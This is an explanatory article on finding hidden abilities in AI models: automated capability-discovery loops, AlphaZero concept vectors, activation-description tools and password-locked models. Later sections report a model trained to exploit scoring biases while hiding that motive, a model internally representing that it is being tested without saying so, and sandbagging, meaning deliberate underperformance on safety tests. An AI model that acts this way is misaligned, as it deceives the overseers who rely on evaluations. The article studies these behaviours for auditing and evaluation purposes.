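Much of the early interest in this ability came from users of base models, which have learned only to predict text. Some users argue that the further training that turns a base model into a helpful chatbot hides abilities. A base model that continues a blog post has to write as its author would, whereas a chatbot has learned to avoid wild guesses and protect private information, so it is less likely to name anyone. If so, evaluators who test only the chatbot will miss abilities that the base model shows unprompted.

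A small test by the blogger dynomight seems to support the argument. Before publishing a post, dynomight asked ten chat models who had written it. Two answered correctly and five named Scott Alexander, a more famous blogger. Another user then tried the base version of Llama 3.1, an older model, and it named dynomight. It added extra letters to the name, probably because a form on the blog had once spelled it that way.

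This is weak evidence, because it involves one author and one post, and none of the ten chat models was the chat version of that base model. The prompts also differed. Earlier, dynomight had made chat models better at chess by changing the prompt, so a chat model's poor result here may be due to a poor prompt.

Two studies compare base models with their chat versions, though neither tests whether they can name people. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity shows that two texts have the same author, using 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages. The AUC was 0.967 for the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.968 for the chat version, so chat training evidently did not remove this information. These scores don't measure style alone, because authors often return to the same subjects.

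Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their chat versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of text from the models' internal activity, but the models could not do so in their answers, and often rated the human texts as more AI-like. Chat training made the answers worse by 0.34 standard deviations on average, which would lower the AUC of a model that had been guessing from 0.5 to about 0.4.

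The effect went the other way on another task. Laubrock asked models whether statements containing "not" were true. Several base models answered badly, although the truth was easy to read from their internal activity, and chat training corrected their answers. Both base and chat models can therefore hold information that their answers don't reflect, and chat training can widen or close that gap.

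The results also depend on how a tester scores the answers. In a pilot study for the same paper, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own German chat messages as AI-written. Yet its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Human readers in a separate experiment reached 0.82.

Chat training doesn't prevent models from recognising authors. The strongest evidence is Desai's study, where nearly all the models were chat models and the best of them named half the reviewers, although we can't tell whether the base versions would do better. Refusals can still hide this ability. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the team used it through Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the developer interface.

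## Letting one model search for another's abilities

Chatbot users found out that models can name authors because a few happened to try it. To rely less on luck, evaluators can have a language model invent the tests. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a system (ACD) in which one model, the "scientist", writes tasks for another, the "subject". The goal was to find "unknown unknowns", the things that test designers don't think to include.

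### One task from start to finish

ACD keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a sample of the archive and writes a new "task family". Each family has two tasks that test the same skill, instructions for the subject, and a short program that scores the answers.

In one published family of tasks, about origami, GPT-4o was both the scientist and the subject. As scientist, it described the family as interpreting and writing origami instructions, and rated its difficulty four out of five. One task asked the subject to describe the result of folding a square of paper along each diagonal, then in half horizontally and vertically, unfolding it after each fold.

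The scientist can revise each family up to five times, checking for errors and adjusting the difficulty based on how the subject did. ACD then converts the family's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of similar texts, and finds the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o compares the new family with these five and decides whether it is "interestingly new". Families in the archive can still overlap a good deal, since the origami family and another about folding a paper crane both passed this filter.

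The subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning in writing before it answers, and needs a 60% success rate to pass. GPT-4o correctly answered that the creases form an asterisk and divide the square into eight triangles. If a task has a single right answer, the scoring program can check the answer directly. For open-ended tasks like this one, the program uses GPT-4o as a judge. The judge accepted the answer, and the family's overall success rate was 100%.

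Finally, ACD groups similar families and has the scientist write a report. It put the origami family in a group of 34 about step-by-step instructions. The report called the result surprising and said it indicated a robust capacity for visualising procedures. That claim is too strong, because many origami models begin with these folds and GPT-4o was probably trained on descriptions of the crease pattern.

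### Five thousand rounds

Lu and colleagues ran ACD for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models:

| Scientist | Subject | Families kept | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each family kept. About a fifth of proposals were still passing the filter at the end, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that ACD had not yet found all of GPT-4o's abilities.

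The number of task families depends heavily on which model writes them. Claude produced more than twice as many as GPT-4o for the same subject, many on unusual topics such as quantum-inspired biology. In three shorter runs, GPT-4o wrote a similar range of tasks each time. Lu and colleagues call this a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but the similarity could equally come from the scientist model's own tendencies, in which case repeated runs would keep missing the same abilities.

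Some of the failures ACD found are convincing. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It also failed to replace "dog" with "cat" when asked to do so while reversing the words of a sentence and capitalising them. Llama 3 could not rotate a three-by-three grid, and it got stuck repeating itself on a logic puzzle.

The surprising successes are less convincing. GPT-4o solved a version of Einstein's riddle, in which clues about five neighbours reveal who keeps the fish. Lu and colleagues say they couldn't find this version online, but its answer, the German, is also the answer to the famous one, so GPT-4o may have recalled the answer from its training data.

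In another success, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from descriptions of its front, side and top. The front and side views both had a triangle on top of a four-sided shape, like a house with a pitched roof. GPT-4o called the solid a square pyramid, which would look like a plain triangle from the front and side. The task was also faulty, because the solid was seven units tall in the front view and five in the side view.

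In the appendix, three of the four examples from Claude's run have answers that seem to belong to other tasks. In one listed success, the instructions ask for a sentence in the invented language Lojban, but the answer discusses a different invented language, Ithkuil. In one listed failure, the instructions ask for a cipher made of ten colours, but GPT-4o used ten animals and encoded the message without a mistake. Since each family has two tasks, the appendix probably pairs one task's instructions with the answer to the other, in which case GPT-4o's cipher may have been a correct answer.

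Lu and colleagues picked these examples by hand after trying two ways to automate the choice. People recruited online found 37% of the results surprising, which was too many to be useful. A model asked to predict what people would find surprising sometimes chose trivial successes and overlooked striking failures. ACD could generate and score tasks by itself, but people still had to identify the discoveries.

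### How well the automatic scores matched people's

In an online survey, people who had used chatbots reviewed tasks from GPT-4o's run on itself, with up to two minutes for each. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also decided whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with the automatic scores:

| | Scored as correct | Scored as incorrect |
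|---|---|---|
| People said correct | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People said incorrect | 17.0% | 4.5% |

Lu and colleagues report high agreement between the scorer and people, with an F1 score of 0.86, but a program that marked every answer correct would have scored 0.88. It would also have agreed with people more often, in about 79% of cases compared with 77%. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, so it is high for any lenient scorer when most answers are right.

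The scoring accepted 92% of the answers that people considered right, but also 79% of those they considered wrong. For a yes-or-no scorer, the AUC is the average of the share of good answers it accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects:

(0.92 + 0.21)/2 ≈ 0.56.

Measured against people's verdicts, the automatic scoring was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. People make mistakes too, especially with two minutes for a hard problem. But GPT-4o's success rate in the survey fell steeply as tasks got harder, while its rate under automatic scoring barely changed. The scoring therefore seems least reliable on difficult tasks, where a success would be most interesting.

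The judge also rejected some correct answers. For example, it failed GPT-4o for giving 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0.

### Choosing the next test

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) addresses the different problem of choosing tests when running all of them would cost too much. Its system, ACE, used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as solving linear equations. o4-mini then wrote 8,529 tasks, about 109 for each capability.

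ACE uses active learning, which means that it chooses each test to learn as much as possible from it. It converts the description of each capability into an embedding and reduces that to a point on a two-dimensional map, so that similar descriptions lie close together. It then assumes that a model's score changes smoothly across the map and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every point an estimated score and a variance. The variance measures how uncertain the estimate is. In the simplest case, with one capability tested so far, no noise and a starting variance of 1,

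variance = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²),

where d is the distance from the tested capability and ℓ sets how quickly scores can change across the map. The variance is 0.22 at half of ℓ and 0.98 at twice ℓ. In other words, a test says a lot about similar capabilities and almost nothing about distant ones.

Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next test. The first picks the capability with the highest variance, and the second picks the one that should most reduce the average variance of the rest. They tried both on the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, using half the capabilities to predict the other half. The two rules reduced prediction error about equally, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

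ACE's checks were more reliable than ACD's, probably because mathematical answers are easier to verify. The researchers solved a sample of 180 tasks by hand and found that eight of the reference solutions were wrong. The checking model rejected seven of those eight, along with 14 of the 172 correct solutions.

ACE is less suited to finding unexpected abilities. The variance formula includes distances but no scores, so a surprising result doesn't lead the program to test nearby unless it also re-estimates ℓ. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest a different rule for finding a model's strengths.

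The smoothness assumption is a bigger problem. Predicting sex and predicting body mass index from a retinal photograph would be close together on the map, yet Google's network was good at only the first. A low score for body mass index would have led ACE to predict a low score for sex. ACE also chose only from the 78 capabilities that o4-mini had listed, although the team hopes to let later versions add new ones during the search.

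### Successors in 2026

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, let results steer the search. Their system starts from an existing test question and writes new ones, either close variants or questions on topics it has neglected. It gives each question a priority,

priority = p + β√(ln N / n),

where p is the share of the follow-up questions that the model got wrong, n is how many times the search has built on this question, N is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how much the search favours neglected questions. The system therefore returns to areas where the model often fails but keeps exploring others. When the search began from a general-knowledge test called MMLU, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 38% of the new questions wrong and Llama 3.1 8B got 86% wrong. These figures don't represent ordinary error rates, because the search looks for questions that the models fail.

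Huang and colleagues use only questions whose answers the system can verify, for example by searching the web or running code. They also look for failures, which are easier to recognise than unexpected abilities. Unlike a wrong answer, a right one is informative only if there was reason to expect the model to fail.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) presents AC/DC, the most direct successor to ACD. AC/DC develops models and tasks together, merging the weights of existing models to make new ones while a larger model writes new tasks for them. The main measure is coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. On average, groups of eight small models covered about 3 percentage points more than GPT-4o, but each group had eight chances at each question and GPT-4o had one. The gain over a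 single small model that answered eight times was about 2 points.

AC/DC discards tasks that no model has solved, because many of them are impossible. The task writer also tries to solve each task itself, which helps catch mistakes. But if a task required an ability that only the subject had, the writer's failure could be mistaken for a fault in the task.

Other systems apply similar loops to agents. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) searches for kinds of simulated user that make an agent fail at a task it could still complete. Scores fell in all 28 combinations of agent and subject area, by a median of 22.9 points. *EvoProbe* (2026) uses the results of cybersecurity tests to write harder ones, but people still have to review the tasks, and its judges may be biased.

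Some models may be weak at exploring without a set task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore simulated environments with no assigned goal, and found that open-source models explored little.

### Which perception cases a loop could have found

ACD could not have found any of the abilities described in the earlier sections. It tests a single text reply, and its instructions forbid the scientist to download data or open files, so the scientist has to make up everything the subject sees. GPT-4o passed 97% of the tasks in a group titled "Visual and Sensory Interpretation and Description", but those tasks contain no images.

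Recognising authors comes closest, because it needs only text. But the scientist could provide only passages it wrote itself, which have no human author to identify, or passages it remembered, which would test memory.

With more data and tools, a similar loop could test for all of these abilities:

| Ability or signal | What the loop would need |
|---|---|
| Sex from retinal photographs | Photographs with each patient's recorded sex |
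| Race from X-rays | X-rays with self-reported race, and records of the machine and view |
| Keystrokes from sound | Recordings with a log of the keys pressed |
| Details hidden in CycleGAN's maps | The network that restores the photographs, and a way to disturb the maps |
| Traits passed through numbers | The means to train a student and a control student |
| Messages hidden in text | A second reader, and a task that the message helps with |
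| Authors of unpublished texts | Texts that have never been public, with their authors' names |

The scientist model would also have to propose the test. It is likely to suggest identifying keystrokes from sound, since people have written about the sound of keyboards for decades. It is less likely to suggest predicting sex from retinal images, because a model trained on what doctors have written might reproduce their assumption that this is impossible. Tests for hidden signals are even harder to propose, because an ordinary street map or list of numbers gives no obvious reason to test it.

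ACD's scientist model must also describe each ability in words before anyone tests it. Identifying a patient's sex is easy to describe, but AlphaZero's ideas about chess, which researchers found by searching inside the network, are not.

The judge is a separate obstacle, because Mahran's principle applies to models as well as people. A judge that can't tell a person's sex from a retinal image might even prefer the answer that nobody can over a correct one, so the loop could record the discovery as a failure.

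### Replacing the judge with measurements

The best reply to these objections is that where reference labels exist, a program can check the answers against them, so the loop doesn't need a model as judge.

A model might also propose distinctions that people would not. Experts have limited time and tend to skip tests that they expect to fail, whereas a model can work through every field in a hospital database with little effort. For example, it could test whether retinal images reveal a patient's sex simply because the database records sex, even if there were no reason to expect that they would.

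Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in their paper on *Nomad*, a system that explores collections of documents and databases. They argue that people rarely know all the questions they could ask of their data, so a system that only answers users' questions will miss much of what the data contains. Nomad maps the subject area, chooses its own hypotheses and passes the findings to a separate verifier.

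Testing so many properties would produce false discoveries. If a loop tested 1,000 properties that the model couldn't detect, about 50 would pass at the usual 5% threshold. A threshold of 0.005% for each property would keep the chance of even one false discovery to about 5%. At that threshold, a model that picked the right picture in 60% of pairs would need about 380 pairs to have a 50% chance of passing. A model as good as Google's retinal network would need far fewer. Large hospital collections have enough photographs for this, but a passing result would still need checks for confounds.

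More elaborate searches can take a lot of compute. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested AutoDiscovery, which uses a measure of surprise to guide its search for hypotheses. It needed about 112 model calls per task, so the researchers ran it on only 40 of their 300 tasks.

The reply works well for sex, race, insurance and keystrokes, because the labels already exist or are easy to collect, but it doesn't help with a property that nobody has recorded. A loop would have to make new measurements for such a property. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes a drug-discovery system that does this by combining a model's reasoning with robotic and hands-on laboratory experiments, then using the results to revise its hypotheses.

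Even a loop that could request new measurements might not choose the right ones. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) examines the limits of choosing experiments one at a time when progress first requires something new, such as an instrument or a way of representing the data. For example, installing a microphone beside a keyboard reveals nothing about the keys until someone also logs what was typed and trains a network on the recordings. A search that values each step only by what it reveals immediately would stay limited to questions that its existing data can answer.

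## Chess concepts without a human name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that strong chess players might lack. They checked whether the ideas were useful before trying to work out what they were. They published the study as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. The network contains much ordinary chess knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, reports that many human concepts can be predicted from the network's activity, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues wanted to find what other chess knowledge the network contains.

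### From rejected moves to a concept vector

The team started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, so it should score about 61% against the other. An idea that explains such a disagreement probably came late in AlphaZero's training and is unlikely to be elementary.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play (a sequence of moves and replies) and weaker lines that it rejects. At every step of a line, the team recorded the activity, z, in a given layer of the network. They looked for a concept vector v, a direction in this activity that corresponds to a distinction the network draws. The vector had to score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

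v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose that a layer had only three numbers, and that these were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) would give scores of 0.9 and 0.4, so it would separate the two.

Many vectors can meet these conditions. The team chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and so leaves out irrelevant information. They also required a minimum gap between the two scores, since a vector of zeros would otherwise qualify. To narrow the choice further, they compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.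 They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary.

This procedure uses only AlphaZero's preferences, so it needs no name for the concept and no human-labelled examples. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post, connects the study to Collin Burns's argument that such searches should still work on systems that surpass humans.

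### Filtering the candidates

To find the useful vectors, the team collected positions in which a vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. If the vector captured a real idea, what the early version learned should carry over to new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

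As a control, the team trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. The chosen positions therefore taught something, but it is less clear that each set taught one specific idea. Students trained on them also did better on random positions, so the chosen positions may have been more instructive in general.

The other filter was for novelty. The team recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. The team then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the directions found in each set of games. They kept a vector only if

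error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions > 0

however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters.

The filter shows which patterns of activity are unusual in human games, not which ideas people lack. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely reach a position that calls for it, so the team had to ask people whether the ideas were new to them.

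### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster who tried it chose a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the cover around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward.

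Four moves later in AlphaZero's line, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six, so they would normally avoid the exchange. White gets no quick win in return and goes on developing its pieces. White has the better position because the Black pawn is on its new square, and would be lost if the pawn had stayed on its starting square.

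Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads to White sacrificing a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed that idea too and, after seeing AlphaZero's line, called the pawn move "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims. They acknowledge that this may not capture it fully, and that it isn't obvious what the two positions have in common. They also found that the vector is connected to the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. Strong players are familiar with each part of the plan, but nobody has a name for the combination.

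### The test with four grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

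| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

(The article gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but its stated gain of 6 points fits 7 out of 16.)

Together, the four got 24 of 52 answers right, up from 13. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two. On the concept behind the bishop move, their score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

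The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. Its other figures imply a larger error. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is much weaker, and this calculation treats the concepts as independent even though only four people took part.

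The study also had no control group. The team assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty. With so few puzzles, though, the later set could have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned from AlphaZero's answers to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who already look for non-obvious ideas.

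A comparison group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the control students in the network experiment did. If that group had improved as much, the gains would have come from exposure to AlphaZero's style rather than from the particular concepts. The teaching study with retinal photographs left a similar question open.

### Measuring success without a name

Unlike the retinal researchers, Schut and colleagues had no target chosen in advance and no reference labels. They could still tell whether a vector was useful because chess games are won or lost. AlphaZero's rating is based on results, so finding more of its moves is a reasonable sign of better play, though an imperfect one, since a grandmaster might find a different move that is just as good and get no credit for it.

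With this measure, a concept could pass every test even if its meaning stayed unclear. A student network, and perhaps a world champion, could learn it from examples. The team could automatically find new positions that illustrated it without being able to say exactly what those positions had in common.

### More distinctions than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme for cases like this in language models. They call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model represents and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. Their central point is that researchers might know where in a network a distinction appears, when it is active and what happens when they alter it, and still be unable to say what it means.

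A counting argument supports the possibility that some concepts have no human name. Any yes-or-no distinction divides a network's possible internal states into two sets. If there are infinitely many states, a theorem by Georg Cantor implies that there are more such divisions than there are finite descriptions in any language, including mathematics and computer code. Some divisions must therefore have no description.

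Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N possible divisions. Each division can therefore be described, if only by listing the states on one side, but most of these lists are far too long to be useful. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, which can be divided in 2^1,024 ways, or about 10^308. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10^200 texts of up to 100 characters, so almost none of the divisions could have a description that short.

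The example also shows that the argument proves little, because nobody would conclude that ten light switches contain ideas beyond human understanding. Nearly all of the divisions are arbitrary lists of settings. The important question is which distinctions a trained network uses, and training selects those that help it predict text or win games. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They say that most divisions shouldn't count as representations, and that whether trained models use any that people can't express is an empirical question.

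Another weakness of the infinite version of the argument is that no actual network computes the indescribable divisions. A trained network is a finite computer file, so any distinction it computes has a finite description, consisting of the file and an instruction about which part of the activity to read. That description would explain nothing to a person, but Cantor's theorem concerns only whether a description exists. The remaining question is whether the distinctions that networks do compute have descriptions short and meaningful enough for people to understand.

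Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but the drop in accuracy doesn't show what those layers represent. They may encode the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or may have discarded them after using them to choose a move.

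Pierucci and colleagues argue that, for a case to be convincing, the distinction would have to recur across many contexts, altering it would have to affect the model's behaviour in a specific way, and attempts to say what it means would have to keep failing or contradicting each other. Their examples are hypothetical, such as a direction that makes widely separated words more likely to share a letter.

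The paper argues that researchers keep finding familiar concepts partly because they search for them. A probe, for instance, needs examples that somebody has labelled. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of known cases of unfamiliar concepts as evidence that none exist, but it isn't evidence that any do.

The last requirement is also hard to meet, because a failure to describe something may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet. For example, novices couldn't sex chicks until someone told them which feature to look for. AlphaZero's concepts fit the proposal only loosely for the same reason. If the grandmasters did learn them, people can grasp these concepts without having names for them.

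### Searching language models without a chosen concept

Several methods already search a language model's activity without a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that learns a large collection of directions and approximates any pattern of the model's activity by adding up a few of them. Someone still has to name the directions afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most.

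These names can be wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) note that a name may predict when a direction is active but describe only something correlated with what the direction does. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon's group in which some directions matched understandable features of the input but had little effect on the model's computation.

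Unsupervised steering uses a program to search for a vector that, when added to the activity in one layer, changes the activity in later layers as much as possible. A person then reads the model's altered replies. The method can bring out behaviour that nobody thought to ask for, but a vector can also have a large effect just by disrupting the model. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any steering effect with that of random vectors of the same size. The search also tends to miss distinctions that have small effects, and the person reading the replies still has to recognise what has changed.

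Other tools translate a model's activity into words. Pierucci and colleagues describe one, the Jacobian lens, which finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the reply. It covers only activity that can influence what the model says.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further by having a model write whole descriptions. One copy of the model receives a single pattern of activity and describes it in English. Another copy reads only that description and tries to rebuild the pattern. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the team measured by

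variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average pattern),

where both errors are average squared distances. The team first trained the writer to summarise text, because without this step some runs turned into gibberish that the other copy could still decode. After this preparation, the score was typically between 0.3 and 0.4. Full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

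### What the descriptions revealed

The tool revealed things that nobody had asked about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This prompted the team to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

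The tool also found signs that Opus 4.6 represented itself as being tested. The team checked 50 random points in each transcript from 16 evaluations. In ten of the evaluations, the tool's descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. In ordinary coding sessions, the tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

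The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers knew the answer in advance. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the program that scored its replies, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with the tool could discover this motive without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents. The directions the autoencoders found included one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind the separate habits. When the tool was trained on a later layer, its output mentioned specific biases but not the motive.

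*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to differences between a model and a further-trained version of it. A tool trained on the original model lost little accuracy on lightly modified versions, so auditors may not need to train a new one for each version. This could help them look for unintended changes.

### Identifying without explaining

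The descriptions often contain false statements. Given a text about Korean royal records, the tool named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby points in the text. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what a model represents about its own situation.

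Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection: a description can contain enough information to identify a pattern of activity without explaining what the pattern does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies exactly one book but gives little information about its argument. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't require the explanation to be true.

They apply this to the evidence that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had shown that the descriptions mentioned testing less often when they made the prompts more realistic, and more often when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested. We would expect this if the model represents that it is being tested, but a pattern that responded only to artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way.

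*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this objection some support. One version of the tool received the activity at 12 consecutive points in a text and had to describe the last. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, without a description, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the full tool. Much of a good score could therefore come from quoting what the model had just read. On the paper's other evaluations, the 12-point version did about as well as the standard one or better, so the copying doesn't seem to have made its descriptions less informative so far.

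Two findings count against the most pessimistic reading. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the reconstruction score, so the descriptions probably don't rely on a private code. Editing them can also change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The description evidently captured something that affects the model's word choice, though perhaps not the whole plan.

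A distinction with no human name would be especially hard for this tool to convey, because the tool has to express everything in English. The reconstructions miss between 20% and 40% of the variance. Some of that may be noise or ordinary detail that didn't fit into a short description, and some may be distinctions that English can't express. The score doesn't separate these possibilities, and it covers only one layer. Even a high score wouldn't rule out such distinctions, since the tool could identify an unfamiliar one by quoting the passage that produced it.

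Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest extending the vocabulary instead. Researchers can add a new word to a language model for one of its own concepts, such as its standard for a good answer, and then discuss the concept with the model. They imagine a chess tutor that teaches an unnamed AlphaZero concept through conversation and puzzles chosen for the student. This approach depends on the model's cooperation, and they accept that it could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model.

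Language models also lack the independent measure of success that chess provided. In the hidden-motive experiment, researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it, and they could describe it in English. Success there doesn't show that a tool could reveal a distinction nobody has words for. A chess-playing language model would allow a fairer test. One group of players could study its moves with descriptions of its internal activity, while another studied only the moves. If the first group then found more of the best moves in new positions, the descriptions would have conveyed something useful that the moves did not.

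## Password-locked models and what a test can rule out

When elicitation fails on an ordinary model, testers can't tell whether the method failed or the model lacks the ability. To avoid this problem, researchers sometimes plant an ability in a model and test whether their methods can find it. A password-locked model shows the planted ability only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is there, then see which methods find it without the password.

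Password-locked models also stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. A developer might train a model to sandbag so that it passes a safety check, or a model might sandbag unprompted if a high score would have consequences it is trained to avoid.

### One good answer is often enough

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to give good answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. For example, a coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. The other tasks were solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, answering multiple-choice questions, and applying simple functions in sequence.

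The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. On faulty programs, the models never got back to the level the password unlocked.

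Poor demonstrations limited the recovery, even when there were many of them. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their hidden level. Testers who can't do a task well may therefore recover only part of what a model can do. When nobody can demonstrate a task, reference labels, such as the sex recorded in a patient's file, can replace demonstrations.

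Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. Training on one branch of maths restored performance on the rest, and a model locked on both maths and coding regained both after training on either. This worked even when each subject had its own password, though less evenly across the multiple-choice subjects. But training on good answers in a subject that wasn't locked did little to remove the lock.

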